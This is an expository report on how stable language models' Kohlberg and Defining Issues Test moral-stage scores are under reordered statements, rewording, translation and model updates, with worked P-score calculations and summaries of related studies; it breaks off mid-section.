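# How stable are the moral stage scores of language models? Prompts, personas, sampling and model updates

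## What a moral stage score is and how it is taken from a language model

Kohlberg's theory of moral development describes how people justify moral decisions and how those justifications change as they grow up. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg presented the first version in his 1958 doctoral dissertation. He sorted justifications into six stages, with fear of punishment at the bottom and universal principles of justice at the top. Psychologists later built tests that place a person on these stages. In recent years, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have published a stage score (a number or a label) for each model.

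People who take the most widely used test twice get fairly similar scores, with a correlation of about .8. With a language model, a tester can reorder or translate the items, assign the model a role, and repeat the test many times. The model behind a given name may also change within a few months. This report examines how much the score moves under such changes, which depends on how the score is obtained.

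### One dilemma, six kinds of reason

Kohlberg began by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. He told them short stories in which two values conflict. The best known, reprinted in Crain's *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985), is about a man named Heinz whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times his own cost. Heinz can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the money, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

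Kohlberg had little interest in whether a boy said yes or no. He wanted the reason. These are typical reasons at each stage, condensed from Crain's examples:

| Level | Stage | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | Stealing is bad, because you get punished for it. |
| Pre-conventional | 2. Exchange | He should steal it; his wife might return the favour some day. |
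| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | He meant well, and no decent husband would watch his wife die. |
| Conventional | 4. Social order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos. |
| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and rights | Her right to live comes before property, though a judge should still punish him lightly. |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal principles | Nobody who might turn out to be the wife would agree to put property above life. |

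A pre-conventional speaker judges as an isolated individual with something to lose or gain. A conventional speaker judges as a member of a family or society and takes its expectations as given. A post-conventional speaker asks what any society ought to protect and judges the existing rules by that standard.

A moral stage score depends on the reasoning behind an answer, not on the action it favours or the vocabulary it uses. A child can defend Heinz's theft with Stage 1 reasoning by saying that he asked first and took nothing big, so he won't be punished. People at Stage 1 and Stage 4 may both object that stealing is against the law, but only those at Stage 4 can explain what laws are for. People at Stage 4 and Stage 5 may both appeal to a "right to life", but at Stage 4 they base it on the authority of a church or a nation, and at Stage 5 on an argument about what any society should value.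 Separating reasoning from vocabulary matters when scoring a language model, because it has absorbed an enormous amount of moral vocabulary.

Kohlberg and his co-workers found hardly anyone who reasoned consistently at Stage 6, and he concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5. By the early 1980s he had dropped Stage 6 from his scoring manual, at least temporarily, and scored every post-conventional answer as Stage 5. So a "Stage 6" label on a model's written answer may refer to a category that Kohlberg's own scorers had stopped using.

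### Producing reasons and recognising them

Kohlberg's original method is the Moral Judgment Interview. The respondent hears a dilemma, answers it, and then takes follow-up questions. In the Heinz dilemma, these include whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence the judge should give him. Trained scorers assign stages to the reasons, and a second scorer independently scores a sample to check agreement. The first volume of Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues' *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987) mostly reviews the theory and the research on it, and ends with detailed instructions for using the scoring system. The second volume contains three equivalent forms of that system.

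James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted a quicker method, and in 1974 he published the Defining Issues Test, or DIT. The respondent reads a dilemma and 12 statements, each raising a consideration that someone might bring to the decision, and picks out the important ones rather than composing an answer. According to Thoma (2023), a long-standing collaborator of Rest's, all of the original stories came from Kohlberg, and the statements were distilled from answers people had given in Kohlberg's interviews. Kohlberg was supportive but amused. As Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond*, he compared measuring moral judgment with a multiple-choice test to turning lead into gold.

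The statements are deliberately short and cryptic. In one story from the DIT-2, the 1999 revision of the test, a starving man in an Indian village considers stealing food from a rich hoarder. The story's 12 statements include whether the community's laws should be upheld, what values will be the basis for social cooperation, and whether the man knows a good recipe for soup from tree bark. Rest thought that a fragment would make sense to people who already had the reasoning behind it, and that everyone else would pass over it. Each story also includes statements that sound lofty but mean nothing (in this one, apparently, a question about "the epitome of eating"), to catch respondents who try to score high by picking whatever sounds impressive.

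In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argued that people have little access to the processes by which they reach moral decisions, so an interview mostly collects their theories about themselves. Rest therefore did not regard recognition as a poor substitute for an interview. The team pointed out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whom Kohlberg admired, while the psychologist Carol Gilligan's sounded like gender feminists. They also suspected that interviews find so little post-conventional thinking because people know more than they can put into words.

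Whether or not that argument holds for humans, it doesn't transfer easily to language models, which have little trouble writing fluent reasons. A model could write a clear Stage 5 paragraph about Heinz and then pick Stage 3 statements from a list, or do the reverse. A DIT score and a stage assigned to an essay are therefore separate measurements, and evidence that one is stable is not evidence that the other is.

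### A test sitting, step by step

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, gave the DIT to seven models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama2-Chat. The models are now outdated, but others have reused the procedure. The researchers send the model one block of text containing the story, the 12 numbered statements and three questions.

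1. The model chooses an action. For Heinz the options are that he should steal the drug, that he should not, or that the model can't decide.
2. The model rates each of the 12 statements from 1 (not important) to 5 (of great importance) for making the decision.
3. The model names the four most important statements, in order.

The researchers then look up the stage of each of those four statements in a key that the respondent never sees. The best-known score uses only the third answer, not the chosen action or the 12 ratings.

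DIT-1, the original test, has six dilemmas. Tanmay and colleagues used five: Heinz, an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, a principal who might stop a student newspaper, a shop manager who might hire a minority applicant despite his customers' prejudice, and students who might occupy a building to protest the Vietnam War. They left out the sixth, about a doctor and a lethal dose of painkiller, because most models didn't answer it, presumably due to content filters. They added four dilemmas of their own, about credit for a research paper, a software bug on a friend's wedding day, a meat-eater in a vegetarian neighbourhood, and a country with clean energy and a hostile neighbour.

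The authors had good reason to write new stories, because the classic ones have circulated for decades and may appear, with commentary, in a model's training data. But they decided among themselves which stage each new statement represents, and rewrote the statements they could not agree on. The key for four of the nine dilemmas has therefore not had the human testing that the DIT-1 key has had.

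More recent studies use newer models and the DIT-2, which has five updated dilemmas. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) ran the test ten times on each of Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5, and analysed six indices per run.

### From four ranks to a number

The P score is the weight that the top four ranks give to Stage 5 and 6 statements. A post-conventional statement earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth, and the total is multiplied by 10:

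$$P = 10 \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{4} (5-i)\, S_i$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the statement in place $i$ belongs to Stage 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise.

In Tanmay and colleagues' example, a model ranks statements 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order. Only 12 and 3 are post-conventional. Statement 12 is first and earns 4 points, and statement 3 is third and earns 2, so P = 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The score for the whole test is the average over the dilemmas. Rest instead adds up the points from six dilemmas and expresses them as a percentage of 60, which gives the same result.

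Two companion scores apply the same weights to the lower stages. The personal-interest score is the total weight on Stage 2 and 3 statements, which appeal to advantage, good intentions and approval. The maintaining-norms score is the total weight on Stage 4 statements, which appeal to law and established roles. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) work through an example with all three scores. A respondent whose top four statements come from Stages 5, 4, 6 and 3, in that order, gets a P score of 60, a maintaining-norms score of 30 and a personal-interest score of 10. The three scores sum to 100 unless the top four include one of the meaningless statements or one of a few anti-establishment statements that belong to no stage.

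The N2 score, which Rest's group introduced in 1997, combines the P score with a measure of how much lower the respondent rates personal-interest statements than post-conventional ones. It has largely replaced the P score in work with people, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. Model studies often still use P, perhaps partly because anyone can compute it by hand. Rest and colleagues wrote in 1999 that N2 had become too laborious for that. The manual the center sells for scoring DIT-1 at home covers only the P score, according to the center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

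The P score is coarse, since on a single dilemma it can only move in steps of ten points. If a model replaces a Stage 5 statement with a Stage 4 statement in first place and keeps the other three ranks the same, its score on that dilemma falls by 40 points. This lowers the average by 4.4 points over nine dilemmas, or by 8 points over the five dilemmas of a DIT-2. One changed choice on one dilemma can therefore shift the published score enough to look like a finding.

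### What chance scores and what people score

A respondent who ranks at random does not score zero. Suppose that $k$ of the 12 statements are post-conventional. Each of the four places then holds a post-conventional statement with probability $k/12$, and the expected score is

$$10 \cdot (4+3+2+1) \cdot \frac{k}{12} = \frac{100\,k}{12}.$$

The Heinz, prisoner and newspaper dilemmas each have three post-conventional statements, which gives a random baseline of 25. The other six dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used have four each, which gives 33.3. The average baseline over all nine is 30.56. The maximum score is also lower on the first three dilemmas, at 90, because the fourth place in the ranking must go to a statement that isn't post-conventional.

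The baseline is an average, and the score from a single random sitting can be well above or below it. When four statements are drawn at random without replacement, the standard deviation is 21 to 23 points on one dilemma and about 7 points on the mean of nine. Roughly one random sitting in three would therefore score below 23 or above 38, so a single score of 37 does not show that a model is doing anything other than guessing.

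Studies of language models compare the models' P scores with those of human groups, usually using the bands that Tanmay and colleagues quote. Two papers from Rest's group can be used to check those bands. The table gives mean P scores, with standard deviations in brackets where they describe the spread among people.

| Group | Band in the model study | Rest and colleagues, 1999 sample | Students followed through college, in Rest and colleagues' 1997 paper |
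|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school | about 20 | 23.0 (10.0), ninth grade | |
| Senior high school | about 30 | 28.7 (11.5), just graduated | |
| College students, average adults | 40 to 46 | 33.7 (14.1), seniors | 35.8 (11.6) as freshmen, 45.8 (13.6) as seniors |
| Graduate students | 53 to 63 | 53.9 (13.1) | |

The figures for the youngest and oldest groups hold up well, but those in between do not. College seniors averaged 33.7 in one sample and 45.8 in the other, and freshmen averaged below 40 in both. Neither sample represents a very broad population. The 1999 sample had 154 usable DIT-1 answer sheets. Its two college groups came from a university in the American South, its youngest and oldest groups came from the upper Midwest, and most of its "graduate students" were finishing a dentistry degree. On this scale, college students average roughly 30 to 46.

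With that caution, the bands help show how large a change in score is. A shift of 10 to 15 points moves a respondent from the middle of one band to the middle of the next, and 7 points are enough to move from the top of the college band to the bottom of the graduate band. GPT-4's first published score, 55.7 in 2023, is less than 3 points above the bottom of the graduate band. The standard deviations show that individual scores overlap considerably between groups, and many college seniors outscore many dentists.

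Random ranking yields a P score of about 29 on the full DIT-1, which is within the range of high-school scores. A teenager and a model that picks statements by their position in the list can therefore both score 30 for unrelated reasons. The ninth graders' score of 23 is below chance, which makes sense, since they prefer the lower-stage statements. When a model's score is "comparable to a high-school pupil", the test may simply have failed to measure its moral reasoning.

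Tanmay and colleagues also assign levels to the bands, describing scores of 40 to 46 as "mostly at the conventional stage". Rest would have objected, since he and his co-authors reject the question of which stage a person is *in* in their 1997 paper. They argue that people use several kinds of reasoning side by side, in a mix that depends on the dilemma and on circumstances, and that assessment should establish to what extent, and under what conditions, someone uses each. A P score of 46 means that 46 per cent of the ranking weight went to post-conventional statements. On this view, the theory predicts some movement between dilemmas, for people and presumably for models, and only movement between equivalent versions of the same dilemma counts against the score.

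Researchers have also long disagreed about what a high score reflects. Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued in 1983 that the difference between conventional and principled answers is really a difference in political ideology. Rest's group accepted that P scores correlate with political attitudes, typically at .4 to .6, but replied that the scores still predict views on issues such as free speech after controlling for political identity and religious fundamentalism. The dispute matters for models mainly because a single line in a prompt can change a model's apparent political identity.

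### What the tester has to decide

Rest and his colleagues left DIT-1 unchanged for more than 25 years so that studies would stay comparable, but people who test language models have no such standard form. Stage theory does not fix the order of the 12 statements, which can be arranged in 479,001,600 ways. Tanmay and colleagues chose eight of these orders and combined them with all six orders of the three answer options, so they tested each model on 48 versions of each dilemma.

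They also had to adjust the wording. GPT-3 gave no coherent answer to the full prompt, so the team used trial and error to find a shorter one that asked only for the action and the top four statements. As a result, the models in this study did not all take the same test. Rewording seems to do little harm when people take the test. The DIT-2 has new stories, new phrasing and a new item order, but when Rest and colleagues gave the DIT-1 and DIT-2 to the same respondents, the scores correlated at .79, about as well as DIT-1 scores correlate when people take that test twice. Whether the same is true for models has to be measured.

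Testers also choose the language. Khandelwal and colleagues translated the dilemmas with Google's translation service, had native speakers check most of the translations, and tested three models in up to six languages. Testers can assign a persona, an identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt. If they assign none, the model responds as the default assistant that its developer trained, which is itself a kind of persona.

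Testers also have to choose the sampling settings. A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the temperature setting controls how much chance enters each choice. Tanmay and colleagues set it to 0, which removes most of the chance. Other testers leave some in, repeat the test and decide how many runs to average. Testers also need to record the model's version, because the name alone may not identify it. Tanmay and colleagues treated the ChatGPT of December 2022 and the ChatGPT of July 2023 as two separate respondents.

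Scoring the DIT mostly means looking up four numbers in a key, though the tester must also decide which answer sheets to discard. In the 1999 sample, the traditional checks for careless or bogus answers removed 46 of 200 people, and a newer set removed 8. Scoring written answers takes much more judgment, because a person or a second language model has to read the reasons and decide whether a phrase like "right to life" belongs at Stage 4 or Stage 5.

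## Reordering the statements and the answer options

The DIT's scoring key assigns a stage to each statement, regardless of the statement's number. If a tester shuffles the 12 statements, a respondent who judges them by content will choose the same four and get the same P score. A respondent who tends to choose items because of their place in a list, which is called position bias, may choose different statements and get a different score.

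### How a position habit turns into a P score

A respondent who ignores the text might always rank statements 1, 3, 5 and 7 as the most important, in that order. If the three post-conventional statements of the Heinz dilemma are in positions 1, 3 and 5, this respondent earns 4 + 3 + 2 points and scores 90, the maximum. If the tester then moves the bottom statement to the top of the list, the post-conventional statements shift to positions 2, 4 and 6, and the same respondent scores 0.

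Over many random orders, these accidents cancel out, and the respondent's average score approaches the random baseline. A tester then has to look at the raw answers to tell a fixed habit from random guessing.

A model that does read the statements may still lean towards the top or the bottom of the list. The cost of this milder bias depends on which rank it disturbs:

| Change in the top four on one dilemma | That dilemma | Five-dilemma test | Nine-dilemma test |
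|---|---|---|---|
| Two post-conventional statements trade places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A post-conventional statement trades places with a lower-stage one just below it | −10 | −2 | −1.1 |
| A post-conventional statement in first place trades places with a lower-stage one in fourth | −30 | −6 | −3.3 |
| A post-conventional statement falls from first place out of the top four, and a lower-stage one replaces it | −40 | −8 | −4.4 |

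People may have position biases too. But Rest's group kept the order of the DIT-1 statements fixed, so any shared bias is already part of the human averages. Comparisons between people remain valid despite this bias, but comparisons between a person and a model are valid only if both are biased in the same way.

### Forty-eight versions of each dilemma

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) first reported the main reordering experiment on the DIT in *Exploring Large Language Models' Cognitive Moral Development through Defining Issues Test*. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models*, described in the previous section, is a later draft with somewhat different numbers. The results are out of date for current models, but the design is still the most thorough available for this test.

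The team gave each model 432 prompts, combining eight statement orders with six option orders for each of nine dilemmas. The temperature was 0, so when an answer changed between prompts for the same dilemma, the new order was the likely cause. The team also applied a presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to repeat words it has already written. This is an odd choice because the model has to write the same statement numbers twice, first to rate the statements and then to rank them. The penalty's effect on the scores is unknown.

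GPT-3, the oldest of the seven models, behaved much like the imaginary respondent above. On different dilemmas, it often named 1, 3, 5 and 7 as its top four, whichever statements were in those positions. Its average P score in the later draft was 29.84, against a random baseline of 30.56. If the eight orders behave like random draws, a respondent who chose only by position should typically score within about 2.6 points of the baseline on this design, as GPT-3 did. One of its successors, text-davinci-002, tended to answer 1, 2, 3, 4, and sometimes 5, 4, 3, 2. The descending series may come from confusion with the five-point rating scale. The team could not obtain a reliable score for that model.

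GPT-3 may have favoured either certain positions in the list or certain numerals. The first statement is always numbered 1, so the two explanations predict the same answers. To separate them, a tester would have to label the statements with letters or number them out of sequence.

The other five models scored above the baseline. GPT-4 scored highest, at 55.68, and text-davinci-003 scored 43.56 in the first draft. (The older of two ChatGPT versions beat the newer one, which the section on model updates covers.) Tanmay and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the models understood the task, and that inference is sound at least for GPT-4. A habit of choosing by position cannot raise an average over well-mixed orders to 25 points above chance, so GPT-4's ranking of the statements must have depended on their meaning.

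It is much harder to tell how much the scores also depended on order. The team report a wide spread across the reordered prompts but show it only in violin plots, which are wider where more scores fall. They give averages but no variance or standard deviation by order, and they don't separate the effect of shuffling the statements from that of shuffling the three options.

Shuffling the options could affect the score even though the chosen action earns no points. A language model writes its answers in sequence, and each one becomes part of the text that it continues. If a new option order flips the answer from "should steal" to "should not steal", the model ranks the statements after giving a different decision, and it may rank statements that fit that decision higher. The 48 prompts therefore provide only eight independent checks on statement order.

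The plots also show a result unrelated to order. On two dilemmas the team wrote themselves, the software bug and the country with clean energy, every model had the same median score and nearly the same distribution. Scores on those two dilemmas seem to depend more on the list of statements than on the model that ranks them.

### Which answers and which dilemmas count

Between the two drafts, GPT-4's score rose from 53.62 to 55.68 and GPT-3's from 29.13 to 29.84. The dilemmas and the reordering scheme appear to be the same, so the team presumably changed which answers they counted. They had already discarded some of GPT-3's responses as arbitrary before averaging the rest. GPT-4's two-point rise is small, but a drop of the same size would have moved it from the graduate band to the gap below.

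The choice of dilemmas has a larger effect. GPT-4 averages 55.68 across all nine dilemmas and 58.81 without the prisoner dilemma. These averages imply a score of about 31 on the prisoner dilemma (9 × 55.68 − 8 × 58.81), close to the baseline of 25. On a test with only five dilemmas, a score that far below the others would lower the average by 5.6 points instead of 3.1.

Changing the set of dilemmas also changes what chance and perfection look like. The five original stories have an average baseline of 28.3 and a maximum of 94. The team's own four have a baseline of 33.3 and a maximum of 100, so a respondent who guesses gains 5 points by switching to them. One way to allow for this is to express a score as a share of the distance from chance to the maximum:

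$$\frac{P - P_{\text{chance}}}{P_{\text{max}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

On this measure GPT-4 covered 38 per cent of the distance on nine dilemmas and 42 per cent on eight. So most of the gain from leaving out the dilemma about the prisoner is real, and only a little of it comes from the higher baseline.

Rest's theory allows for such differences between dilemmas, so the problem is how the scores are reported. The averages over five, eight and nine stories can all be called "the P score of GPT-4", and a reader who sees one can't work out the others. Content filters had already removed the doctor dilemma, so the developers' safety policies partly determined which test the models took.

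### Averaging over orders

Averaging over several orders greatly reduces one source of error, the chance effect of any single order. Suppose, for lack of a published figure, that a model's score on one dilemma varies with a standard deviation of 15 points from order to order. A five-dilemma test in one order then has an error of about 15/√5, or 6.7 points, from this source. With nine dilemmas and eight orders, the error falls to 15/√72, or 1.8 points. The 2023 averages may therefore be fairly precise as averages, while a score from one fixed order could be off by the distance between two human bands.

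Twelve orders can balance the list completely, unlike the eight-order design. The tester starts from any order and repeatedly moves the last statement to the top, so that after 12 rounds every statement has stood in every position exactly once. A respondent who chooses purely by position then scores exactly at the baseline, whereas with eight orders the score only comes close. However, rotation keeps mostly the same statements next to each other, so a statement that looks better after a meaningless one would keep that advantage in nearly every round.

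But a position bias doesn't disappear from a balanced average. It pulls the average towards chance. Imagine a model that ranks by content in 60 per cent of the orders, with a P score of 72, and falls back on position in the other 40 per cent. Its average is

$$0.6 \times 72 + 0.4 \times 30.56 \approx 55.4.$$

A second model chooses the same statements in every order and always scores 55.4. The two models have the same average, which is almost the same as GPT-4's, but the first has a strong preference for post-conventional statements that it applies unreliably, while the second has a moderate preference that it applies every time. A user who asks the first model one question can't predict which kind of ranking it will give. The standard deviation across orders would distinguish the two models, which the mean alone can't do. The same pull can also raise scores, so a model whose content-based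 choices score 15 would look more principled than it is.

### Order effects in newer models

No one appears to have published a reordering test of the DIT, or of a close relative, on models from 2025 or 2026. Khandelwal and colleagues reused the DIT in 2024 to study translation, but their models are also outdated. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also studies moral stages, but it uses free answers to dilemmas, so it has no list of statements to shuffle. The remaining evidence is on verdicts, meaning which option a model prefers or how guilty it rates a defendant. Such studies can show that order still matters in moral questions, but not how much it changes a P score.

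The Moral Machine is a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone has to die. An earlier study had concluded that language models largely share human preferences in these cases, such as sparing the larger group. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran its code and found that the order of the two options was poorly balanced. Answering "Case 1" spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. A model that simply tended to answer "Case 1" would therefore appear to prefer saving more lives. Similarly, a model that favours certain positions in a list can appear post-conventional if the post-conventional statements happen to be in those positions.

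Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and put the same scenarios to four open models in 16 formats. Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for just 12.61 per cent of the scenarios. The figures for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B were 1.28, 0.01 and 0 per cent. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed a fifth of the Llama 3.1 answers. The temperature was 0.6, so chance accounts for some of these changes. All four models are small or old by present standards.

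Mistral's answers help distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a label. Swapping the two labels while leaving the texts in place changed 10 per cent of its answers, and swapping the texts changed 78 per cent. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label. If "changed" means that the model spared a different group, a preference for a particular position fits better, because the label swap kept each text in the same position and changed few answers. The same two swaps would show whether a model that ranks "1, 3, 5, 7" is following numerals or positions.

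Order can also affect a model's answer through what the model has just read. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, with the incriminating evidence either before or after the exonerating evidence, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. Each model gave 720 final ratings under the baseline instructions. In half of the conditions, it also had to give a rating midway. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same cases.

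| Respondent | Interim rating? | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Order affected the newer model much less than the older one, and less than the people, but it still had some effect. Telling the models to act as legal experts, to take their time or to prepare to justify their rating did not reliably remove the effect. Bessis and colleagues distinguish this kind of order effect from a bias towards certain answer positions. Both could affect DIT responses, because a respondent reads 12 considerations one after another and then chooses among them by number.

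Newer models don't all improve in the same way. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, separately varying the wording of the question, the printed order of the answers and their labels. Position bias was scored from −1 (always choosing the last option) to +1 (always choosing the first). With extended reasoning switched off, the score was −0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both Gemini models favoured the first option. Changing the labels could reverse a model's bias, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from every later test. More reasoning reduced the bias in some cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from −0.13 to −0.02 at its maximum reasoning setting.

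Huang also found that these biases mattered mostly when a model was nearly undecided, in which case its answers split. When it clearly favoured one course of action, rearranging the answers made no difference. If that carries over to the DIT, a model with one clearly preferred statement should keep it in first place under any order. The changes should occur in third and fourth place, where several statements are close in preference and a change moves the score by only 10 or 20 points. Scores would be less stable on a dilemma where the model favours two statements from different stages about equally. This is a guess, because Huang tested a different task, but anyone with the 48 raw answers per dilemma could check it.

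The closest recent parallel to a DIT ranking comes from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They showed five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions in which someone violates a moral principle such as fairness, loyalty or care, and asked which violation was worse. They used the probabilities of the first word of each answer to work out whether a model's choices fitted a consistent ranking of the principles. They tested each model on six sets of descriptions, in both presentation orders, with reasoning switched off.

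In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order within the pairs changed either the ranking or where the choices failed to form a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with three of its six sets unaffected. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second-mildest when only the order was reversed.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, as evaluators commonly do. The disorder disappeared in the averages, and four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings in the individual sets. An average P score over 48 prompts could hide the same kind of disorder and describe a mix of moral considerations that the model never chose.

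## Rewording and translating the test

Shuffling keeps the test's wording the same. When a tester changes the wording, it is less obvious that the respondent is still taking the same test. Researchers often group paraphrases, different questions, different story details and translations together as "prompt sensitivity", but a change in the stage score is a fault in only some of these cases.

### Heinz rewritten four ways

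Suppose the original text reads: "A druggist charges Heinz $2,000 for a drug that might save his wife. Should Heinz steal it?"

| Change | Rewritten text | Should the stage stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A pharmacist wants $2,000 from Heinz for a medicine that could save his wife. Should Heinz steal it? | Yes |
| Different question | A druggist charges Heinz $2,000 for a drug that might save his wife. Is it morally permissible for Heinz to steal it? | Largely, though the verdict may change |
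| Different detail | A druggist charges Heinz $2,000 for a drug that might save a stranger. Should Heinz steal it? | Not necessarily |
| Translation | Un farmacéutico le cobra a Heinz 2.000 dólares por un medicamento que podría salvar a su esposa. ¿Debería Heinz robarlo? | Yes, if the translation is equally easy or hard to understand |

A paraphrase poses the same problem as the original, so any difference in score is measurement error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) uses the psychologists' term "parallel-forms reliability" for the expectation that a language model's scores should be consistent across prompts with the same meaning.

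The second change is subtler, because asking whether the theft is "permissible" is different from asking whether Heinz "should" commit it. A respondent who puts the right to life above property can say that the theft is permissible, but that Heinz shouldn't commit it because he ought to press for a cap on drug prices first. Both reasons belong to Stage 5, even though the verdicts differ.

Only some changes to the story's details should affect the answers. Moving the theft to a rainy Tuesday should change nothing, but replacing the wife with a stranger removes the duties of a husband, and a respondent who relied on those Stage 3 reasons has to find others. On the DIT, any statement that mentions a husband no longer fits the story, so the tester needs new statements and a new scoring key.

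Translating the DIT takes more care than translating an interview, because a translator who clarifies one of Rest's deliberately cryptic statements makes that statement easier to choose. People's verdicts can also change with the language. Khandelwal and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

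### Paraphrases and small edits

No published study appears to have tested how paraphrasing alone affects stage scores. Such a study would reword the DIT's statements or one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, keep the meaning and everything else fixed, and compare the resulting stages. Tanmay and colleagues wrote a shorter prompt for GPT-3, but there are no full-prompt results to compare it with because GPT-3 could not answer the full prompt. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares alternate forms of questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, a design that would also suit the DIT.

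The most detailed evidence on rewording is about verdicts and comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided who was at fault.

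| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retelling the story in the third person | 27.3% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
| Removing the instructions, so that the model simply responds to the post | 55.0% |

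Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5 per cent as noise, because the models' verdicts varied between runs on 8.3 per cent of the unedited posts. This comparison overstates the noise, because the 8.3 per cent counts every post on which any of three runs differed, whereas they ran each edited post once and compared the result with the model's usual verdict. A single rerun of an unedited post would probably differ from the usual verdict about a third as often, in roughly 3 per cent of cases. So even trivial edits seem to have had a small effect.

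The small edits alter details, and the retellings alter who is speaking and how the closing question reads, so none of these changes is a pure paraphrase. But the retellings kept the conflict the same and still changed about a quarter of the verdicts. Having Heinz tell his own story might affect the verdict similarly, though nobody knows how it would affect the stage score.

Verdicts may also be more fragile than the considerations behind them, which are closer to what the DIT measures. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 newly generated cases, then added irrelevant details, an unrelated short story or an old chat history. The models often listed a different number of features, but the content stayed similar. This is encouraging for the DIT, but software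 judged the similarity by comparing numerical representations of the text, which can miss small but important differences. A P score also depends on which consideration comes first, so two lists with the same content could still produce different scores.

### When a score ought to move

A score can also be too stable. A model that recognises a famous story and repeats what people usually say about it may give the same answer even when the story has been changed.

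Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier psychology studies and changed a few letters or words in each so that the meaning changed a great deal. In one description, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which they changed to "to shave him". They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The average human rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rating went from −3.90 to −3.82, although the researchers had told it that strange wording was not a mistake.

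Across all 30 items, ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at .54 for people and .99 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 70B and a version of it trained on human responses were closer to people, at .80 and .83, and their difference from people was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the altered items are absurd, such as one involving an elderly mosquito. All of these models are also old or small, so the result may not hold for current models.

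A useful control for the DIT would be to test a model on both a paraphrase that should not change its ranking and a version in which the druggist offers the drug for free. A model that still ranks the conflict between life and property first in the second version is probably recalling the original story. Without this control, a tester can't tell whether a ranking that stays stable under paraphrase comes from sound judgment or from recall.

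### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. In an earlier study, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, was much more willing to pull the lever than GPT-4o. They concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian, or more inclined to choose whatever saves the most lives. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and several wordings.

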